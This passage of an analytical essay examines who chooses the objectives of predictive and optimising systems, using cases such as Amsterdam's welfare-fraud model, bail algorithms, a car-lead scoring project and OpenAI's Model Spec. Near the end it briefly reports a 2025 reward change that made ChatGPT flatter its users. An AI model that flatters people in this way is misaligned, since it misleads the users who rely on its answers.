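| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Partly. An investigation can find an error, but simpler help might correct it. |
| The label differs from the goal | Yes. Officials' subjective judgements stood in for incorrect applications. |
| The training data differs from real use | Yes. Suspicious cases were far more common in the training data. |
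| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Unclear. The model did little or no better than caseworkers, but a different one might have. |
| Performance differs between groups | Yes. Reweighting reduced one gap and widened others. |
| People can't effectively contest decisions | Partly. Staff could see what had raised a score, but the register entry describes no way for applicants to contest a flag. |
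| People change their behaviour to get a better score | No evidence. The pilot lasted only a few months. |

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues had argued that some policy problems require only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, for example, needs to know whether it will rain, but not what causes rain. Wang and colleagues reply that few real problems are like this. Setting a high bail because someone seems likely to reoffend can make reoffending more likely. This first flaw applies less clearly to Smart Check, which is closer to the umbrella example because an investigation doesn't change whether the original application was correct. Even so, investigating may not be the best response to a mistake on a form.

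The flaw of unequal performance has a mathematical basis. If a score means the same thing for everyone but two groups differ in how often they have the predicted outcome, an imperfect model generally can't also give honest members of both groups the same risk of a wrongful flag. Developers have to decide which inequality to accept, as Amsterdam did. But this trade-off doesn't explain why the bias reversed in the pilot.

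Making decisions easier to contest may not make the people affected more willing to accept them. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased their trust in AI and didn't change their fundamental opposition to it. Explaining how the score works could also help people game it, so fixing one of the seven flaws can make another worse.

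Three of the flaws clearly apply to Smart Check and two partly do, even though its developers tried hard to avoid such problems. This is good evidence that the flaws recur, but weaker evidence that better design can't remove them, because the city could have raised the threshold and collected more representative data.

### From flaws to legitimacy

Wang and colleagues argue that the public accepts these systems because it believes promises of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. If a system falls short of those promises, officials who use it exceed the power the public entrusted to them. The researchers therefore call the whole category "presumptively illegitimate". Developers would have to show that a system avoids the flaws before anyone uses it, and civil society would no longer have to prove harm each time. The abstract of the 2024 version of *Against Predictive Optimization* drops that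 phrase and says that the systems "fail on [their] own terms", but it still puts the burden of proof on developers.

The researchers want stricter standards when a government makes the decision, when people have no alternative, when the consequences are severe, and when the decision imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. All four count against Smart Check. Groot Wassink effectively applied the burden of proof they recommend when he stopped the project because the city couldn't rule out discrimination.

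By this standard, however, a Smart Check that worked as promised might have been legitimate, and the Participation Council's objection would still have applied. Wang and colleagues leave out criticism of the institutions that use these systems because officials can say that these matters are outside their control. Their argument is therefore harder for officials to dismiss, but it doesn't settle whether a city should screen all its poorest residents to find a small number of fraudulent claims.

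They suggest several alternatives, including simple published rules and partial lotteries. A lottery would give every applicant the same chance of being investigated. But if 3 per cent of applications are fraudulent, about 97 of every 100 people chosen at random would be investigated for fraud they hadn't committed. A small random sample alongside the usual selection seems more sensible, because it would show how many errors the usual method misses.

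### Whether people choose better

Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials. Caseworkers have an objective too, but nobody has written it down, and two caseworkers may disagree about what looks suspicious. An auditor can rerun a model with one detail changed, which is hard to do with a person. Amsterdam discovered its caseworkers' biases only because it needed something to compare the model with.

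Mullainathan has argued that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. Smart Check only partly supports this. Its developers could change the model within months, while nobody systematically corrected the caseworkers' bias. But the improvement disappeared when the city used the model on new applicants.

Better evidence that an algorithm can outperform people comes from a 2018 study of bail decisions in New York City by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and three colleagues. Judges had to decide whether to release defendants before trial, and an algorithm predicted who would fail to appear in court. In a simulation that kept the number of people in jail the same, following the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent, counting failure to appear as a crime. The city could instead jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. The algorithm could reduce racial disparities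 at the same time.

These figures depend on outcomes that nobody observed. The algorithm would release some people whom judges jailed, and there is no record of whether those people would have come back to court. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) calls this the *selective labels* problem, because the data come from the same decisions that researchers want to improve.

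Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided the problem by comparing strict and lenient judges, whose cases were similar because the courts assigned them almost at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and let the algorithm choose ten more to jail. If fewer of the remaining 80 missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better. The simulation behind the largest gains also has to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, using the outcomes of similar defendants who were released. Those estimates will be too optimistic if judges saw signs of risk that the data don't include.

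Judges may also care about outcomes other than the one the algorithm predicts. Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* notes that failure to appear was the only legal basis for these decisions in non-felony cases, but a judge might still consider whether someone would lose their job if jailed. Scoring judges and the algorithm on missed court dates favours the algorithm, which was built to predict them. Kleinberg and colleagues checked some other aims and found that every category of crime, including violent crime, fell under the algorithm. They didn't model whether a judge should set bail or how high it should be.

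UChicago Crime Lab (2024) reanalysed the New York data with a method that allows for judges' own preferences and for information missing from the records. The economist Ashesh Rambachan, who developed the method, estimates that at least 20 per cent of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Hidden information and different values therefore can't explain all the judges' apparent errors. The estimate is a cautious minimum, so the other judges may also predict poorly.

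Amsterdam has the same gap in its data, because it can't be sure whether an application that nobody investigated contained a mistake. The city also hasn't published a comparison like the one between strict and lenient judges. It therefore has much weaker evidence than New York that a good model would choose better than its staff.

Even a fair comparison between judges and an algorithm covers only the decision about whom to jail. Wang and colleagues cite research in which reminders made defendants less likely to miss their court dates. In Amsterdam, more help with the application form might similarly prevent some errors without anyone deciding whom to investigate.

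## Who chooses the objective, and who can reject it

Amsterdam's benefit recipients could object to Smart Check because the city told them what it was for. In several of the other cases, people learned what a system was optimising for only from an audit or a leak. Secrecy partly explains this, but some philosophers and computer scientists think optimisation itself makes the choice of goal easy to overlook, even for the people making it.

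### Whether reason can judge its goals

In the magazine *Aeon* in October 2026, the philosopher Sasha Mudd traced much of AI research back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume (Neely, 2026, *Boards ask how a model performs*). Hume thought that we use reason to find the means to ends that reason did not set. AI systems fit this description well, because people judge them by how well they pursue goals supplied from outside. Immanuel Kant thought that we can also use reason to judge whether an end is worth pursuing.

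Mudd argues that defining intelligence as optimisation still leaves Kant's question to be answered, and that whoever controls the objective function answers it, often without noticing. Ends that nobody debates become defaults such as profit, speed and engagement, and "what cannot be justified openly is smuggled in as architecture". An article in Stanford Social Innovation Review compares this to markets, which often turn questions about value into questions about price.

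In *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation*, a short comment on Mudd's essay, Downes (2026) praises the essay's account of the two philosophers but disagrees with its conclusion. Downes doesn't explain why, but does point out that Hume's "passions" include a moral sense, which the essay doesn't discuss.

This omission weakens the link between Hume and unexamined goals. A follower of Hume can reject a goal because it is cruel, and can change their mind after learning whom it hurts, so people don't have to side with Kant to reject an objective. Mudd's more important claim is that goals in organisations get settled without anyone arguing for them. This is a factual claim that researchers can test by watching people build a system.

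### How "quality" became a credit score above 500

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe a project that one of them observed while working as a data scientist at "DataVector", a large American internet company, for six months in 2017. Its subsidiary "CarCorp" sold car dealers the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit or little credit history. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

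Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at the person's salary, others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. But they agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, so they defined quality as whether the dealer could finance the purchase. Since dealers had different financing rules, the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to lend to them.

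That required records of dealers' past decisions, which few dealers shared. Credit scores looked like a substitute, but CarCorp had them for only about 10 per cent of its leads, so the team hoped to predict the rest. The scores it did have were in overlapping ranges. One supplier might use 476–525 and another 451–500. Then the business analysts pointed out that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the data scientist could stop trying to reconcile the ranges and predict only whether each person was above or below 500.

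The model did barely better than a coin flip. Free tax data didn't improve it, and the team decided against buying commercial data because it couldn't tell in advance whether the data would help. The company halted the project two months later. One analyst blamed the difficulty of telling one low credit score from another, an explanation that left out the original problem of deciding what made a lead good.

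Each change was a sensible response to missing data, but the changes would have affected borrowers differently. Most people had some chance of reaching a dealer under the matching plan, while someone with a score of 490 might never reach one under the 500 rule, even if dealers had lent to similar people before.

Matching would have repeated any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, whereas the cut-off might have led dealers to consider people they used to turn away, so Passi and Barocas don't conclude that matching was fairer. Someone had to decide which mattered more, but the team never explicitly discussed the ethics of its choices. The available data and the cost of getting more influenced those choices much more.

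This is good support for Mudd's claim that ends get settled by default. It is only one project and failed before it could affect borrowers, but the researchers saw similar patterns in several others at the company. The project also suggests that "smuggled" is too strong for many cases, since nobody at CarCorp seems to have been hiding anything.

Neely applies Mudd's argument to companies and proposes a test. For every important AI system, executives should know what it is meant to pursue, who decided on that goal, what they gave up for it and when they will reconsider it. CarCorp would have struggled to say who decided. The test would make someone responsible, which is useful, but it wouldn't give borrowers any say in the goal.

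### Value judgements inside the formula

A team that agrees on its goal still has many choices to make. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) follow an optimisation from the first model to its use and look for value judgements at each step. The table is based on their examples.

| Step | What someone has to decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Whose interests count | A board without union members may put dividends ahead of pay |
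| Decision | What is open to change, and who controls it | A model treats a fine as a single number and leaves out the officials who deliberate about it |
| Constraints | Which values only need to reach a minimum | A developer must include some rent-stabilised flats |
| Measurement | Which facts to keep | A bus becomes a capacity, a route and a fuel level |
| Computing | How much realism to give up for a problem a computer can solve | A company calls the answer to a simplified problem "optimal" |
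| Application | Whether the answer suits the real situation | Police go where past records show crime, and so record more crime there |

Moving a value from the constraints to the objective can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer is planning 100 flats. Each earns $10,000 a year at market rent or $2,000 if its rent is stabilised. If the developer maximises profit and must include at least 20 stabilised flats, the best plan has exactly 20 and earns $840,000. If the developer instead maximises the number of stabilised flats and must earn at least $600,000, the best plan has 50. Both formulas include affordable housing and profit, so a list of the values in each would be the same.

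Laufer and colleagues also discuss investment firms, which were slow to adopt software for choosing portfolios. According to a paper they cite, the main reason was probably political, because managers didn't want to hand decisions over to quantitative analysts. The managers had enough power to refuse the software, but workers whose hours are allocated by a staffing program rarely do.

Laufer and colleagues object that a number produced by a computer can look objective and complete, so people may not ask what it leaves out. Any way of making decisions leaves things out, so none of this makes optimisation illegitimate, and they don't claim that it does.

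### When people adopt the metric as their own

People can also lose sight of a goal they chose for themselves. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple on a European holiday who turned down the opera because it wouldn't give them enough steps on their Fitbits, and who cancelled dinners with a friend if they hadn't reached the day's target. They had probably never decided that walking mattered more than art or friendship, but walking was the only one of the three that their Fitbits counted.

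In *value capture*, a person or group starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings offer a simpler version of those values, usually a number, and that version comes to dominate their decisions unmodified.

Nguyen's main example is the ranking of American law schools by *US News & World Report*. Drawing on work by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, Nguyen writes that law schools used to have different missions, such as research, corporate law or serving a poor local community. Applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal career. After the rankings appeared, most applicants seemed simply to want the highest-ranked school.

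The schools changed too, partly because of ordinary incentives. A school that kept an unusual mission fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants, so its administrators had to respond even if their own values stayed the same. Value capture better describes what happened to the applicants, many of whom cared about the ranking for its own sake.

Value capture overlaps with surrogation, in which a manager comes to treat a survey score as customer satisfaction itself. But surrogation is a mistake about what a number measures, and value capture doesn't require one. Someone can know that a step count isn't health and still plan their holiday around it. They may even have bought the device to pressure themselves into walking more, and if they do walk more, it is harder to say what went wrong.

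Nguyen argues that people who adopt an institution's metric as their own goal have outsourced the work of deciding what they value. Institutions need measures that are stable and easy to collect from large numbers of people, so their metrics can't fit each person's circumstances. Neth agrees that metrics distort people's values but thinks this doesn't show that using them is bad overall, since a simple measure can guide decisions when the real value is too complicated to assess. Nguyen allows for this kind of use, since a person who follows a step count for a few months, then asks whether they feel better and drops it if they don't, is still in control.

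Value capture is a problem for anyone who wants to let the people affected choose the objective. If asked what law schools should aim for, applicants might well answer "a higher ranking".

### The case for writing the objective down

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* that algorithms can make trade-offs between competing values easier to see, because an algorithm has to be specific. The law forbids discrimination, but human decisions are often too ambiguous for a court to tell whether anyone has discriminated. An employer who rejects an applicant can give a plausible reason afterwards, and may not know the real one.

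Because the care management algorithm's label was explicit, researchers could replace total cost with chronic conditions and measure how much the selected patients' share of costs fell and their share of illness rose. A hospital board could then have debated whether that trade-off was worthwhile. If nurses had chosen the patients by instinct, the board would have found it much harder to identify the trade-off.

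This is a strong reply to Mudd, because decisions made without an objective function also have goals. A loan officer may favour people who resemble earlier customers without thinking about it. Even a bad formula gives critics something more definite to attack, and removing it could leave the same goal in place but make it harder to find.

Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits depend on suitable rules and safeguards. One requirement is that people outside the organisation can see the objective. Facebook's engineers knew the weights and argued about them for years, but users learned of them mainly from leaked documents. CarCorp's borrowers had no way to know that a cut-off of 500 was under discussion.

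Someone who objects must also be able to get the objective changed. Twitter published its ranking weights in 2023, but users who disliked them could only complain or leave. The health-care case was unusual because the researchers had access to the objective function and the manufacturer was willing to work with them on a new label.

The published objective also has to be the one that led to the decision. Laufer and colleagues point out that any decision can be presented as the solution to some optimisation problem. If a city has to close one of three libraries, for example, it could present closing any of them as the best choice under some objective.

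| Library | Annual cost | Cost per visit | Distance to the next library |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | $900,000 | $5 | 3 km |
| Hill | $400,000 | $8 | 4 km |
| River | $500,000 | $4 | 1 km |

Closing the North library saves the most money, closing Hill removes the most expensive visits, and closing River leaves users with the shortest journey to another library. An official who has already chosen Hill can announce that the city is minimising its cost per visit, and the calculation will be correct. Critics would need to know which objectives the city considered, and when, to discover that the official chose the objective after choosing the library.

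Publishing a metric can increase its influence. The law school rankings came to dominate applicants' choices because they were public. Disclosure therefore works best when it happens before a system is in use and includes the alternatives its developers rejected.

### Developers who publish their aims

If people can change an objective, someone has to decide which people. Acemoglu notes that the leaders of AI companies now talk about systems that depart from human goals, and asks which humans they mean. The leaders' wealth and political influence have grown enormously, and their interests differ from those of American workers and of people in poorer countries. Keeping AI systems from departing from human goals would not settle whose interests they serve, so the two problems need different responses.

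Acemoglu doesn't trace any particular objective to these interests, so the argument establishes a conflict of interest but not its effects. But current objectives clearly leave some people out. When a chatbot's training rewards the approval of users who ask about a quarrel, the person they quarrelled with has no say in what is rewarded.

In one arrangement, developers choose the objective and publish it. OpenAI does this with its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and the others are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under the spec, models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and should usually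 treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of what they value.

The document gives critics something to compare with the models' behaviour. It also openly ranks some considerations above others, which is roughly what defenders of written objectives want. OpenAI retired much of the detailed guidance on style because it thinks more capable models need judgement in cases the instructions don't cover. That may produce better answers, but outsiders can check whether a model follows a specific rule more easily than whether it follows a value such as "care".

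A public statement of a model's values is different from the objective function used in training. In 2025 a change in the mix of reward signals made ChatGPT flatter its users, and nobody could have detected that change by reading such a statement. Even if OpenAI disclosed the objective completely, it would still be the one choosing it. Users can switch to another company's model, but people affected by what a user does with the model can't.

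### Letting those affected decide

WeBuildAI gave more of the decision to the people affected. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described it in 2019, after working with a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food and has volunteers deliver it. The charity had to choose a recipient organisation for each donation. Choosing the nearest one saves volunteers' time, but one in a poorer area may do more good.

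Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff compared pairs of possible recipients, which differed in factors such as travel distance and local poverty, and said which should get the food. The researchers used each participant's choices to build a model of that person's priorities. Participants could also write explicit rules, and they checked whether the model represented their views.

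When a donation arrives, every model ranks the possible recipients and the system combines the rankings with a *Borda count*. With three options, each first place earns two points, each second place one, and each third place none. The example below is invented.

| Model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | Pantry | School | Shelter |
| Volunteer | Pantry | School | Shelter |
| Recipient organisation | School | Shelter | Pantry |
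| Staff member | Shelter | School | Pantry |

The school wins with five points, ahead of the pantry with four and the shelter with three. The pantry has more first places, but two of the models put it last. This voting rule favours options that most participants find acceptable.

Participants considered the process fairer and felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. Lee and colleagues also found that the algorithm distributed donations better, and that building it revealed inconsistencies in how the charity's staff had been deciding. This is encouraging evidence that people without technical training can help set an objective. But the group was small, and everyone involved broadly wanted the charity to succeed, whereas welfare applicants and fraud investigators would have much less in common.

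Someone still has to choose who takes part and how much each group's vote counts. The participants voted on how to distribute food by ranking recipients, which gave them no way to say that the charity shouldn't use an algorithm at all. The recipients' council in Amsterdam could reject the whole project, but its decision was only advisory. A process that gave people real control would have to let them adjust or reject the objective and bind the organisation to their decision.

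### Aims the law rules out

A legislature can forbid an aim even when a developer and all its customers like it. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act lists such bans, and the original list has applied since February 2025. It covers some forms of social scoring, and systems that predict solely from a person's profile or personality whether they will commit a crime. It also bans inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

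Many of these bans don't depend on how well the system works. An employer that uses software to read workers' emotions can't defend it by showing that it is accurate and treats every group equally. Accuracy scores and fairness tests can't capture this kind of objection.

But the bans are narrow. A system that ranks posts by engagement would break the rule on manipulation only if it met several conditions, including significant harm. The Act classes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits as high-risk, which means they are allowed if they meet certain requirements. A model like Smart Check would therefore probably be legal if its developers met those requirements.

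Laws of this kind probably work best against aims that most people reject but companies would be tempted to pursue. They are a poor way to choose between two defensible objectives, such as CarCorp's two definitions of a good lead. A parliament also can't review every project, and it may take years to ban something that a company built in a few months.

### Deciding not to build

Developers can also reject an objective by not building the system. Laufer and colleagues observe that refusing a tool is sometimes the right choice, especially when its objectives are contested or conflict. Eric Baumer and Six Silberman proposed three questions in *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* (2011). Would a simpler or non-technical approach work just as well? Would the technology cause more harm than the problem it addresses? Does it solve the actual problem, or only a version of it that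 a computer can handle?

The first question applies to Amsterdam, where clearer forms might have prevented some of the errors that the model was supposed to find. The last applies to CarCorp, whose team replaced "which leads are good?" with "whose score is above 500?" because the score question looked easier to answer with the data they had.

Passi and Barocas discuss a practice in American university admissions that is harder to judge with these questions, because it works as intended. A university has $20,000 to spend on financial aid, enough to cover a poor student's full tuition for a year. It can instead split the money into four discounts of $5,000 for richer students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Each pays the remaining $15,000 a year, so together they bring in $240,000 over four years. A model that predicts how large a discount each applicant needs to enrol makes this strategy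 more effective.

A more accurate model would not satisfy someone who objects to universities recruiting in this way. Passi and Barocas cite one writer who considers the goal wrong from the start and another who argues that data mining itself encourages this kind of recruitment. They find both views incomplete, because the goal takes shape while people work out what they can measure and predict.

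A competitor may build the system anyway, so one company's refusal achieves little unless others also refuse or the law binds them all. Refusal also leaves the existing process in place, which may be worse. These objections don't always apply. A welfare office has no competitor that will screen its applicants instead, and the university could go on awarding scholarships by need.

Rejecting an objective is also easier for some people than for others. Large platforms in the EU have to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, so their users can reject one objective for themselves without persuading anyone else. People who need welfare or a car loan can't opt out so easily, and have to rely on officials, employees or lawmakers to reject the objective for them.

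Those people may also have only a brief chance to reject the objective. At CarCorp, a reviewer who approved the project on its first day would have approved an effort to find better leads. An analyst helpfully suggested the cut-off of 500 later, so a reviewer would have had to return after the data scientists had begun work to object to it.
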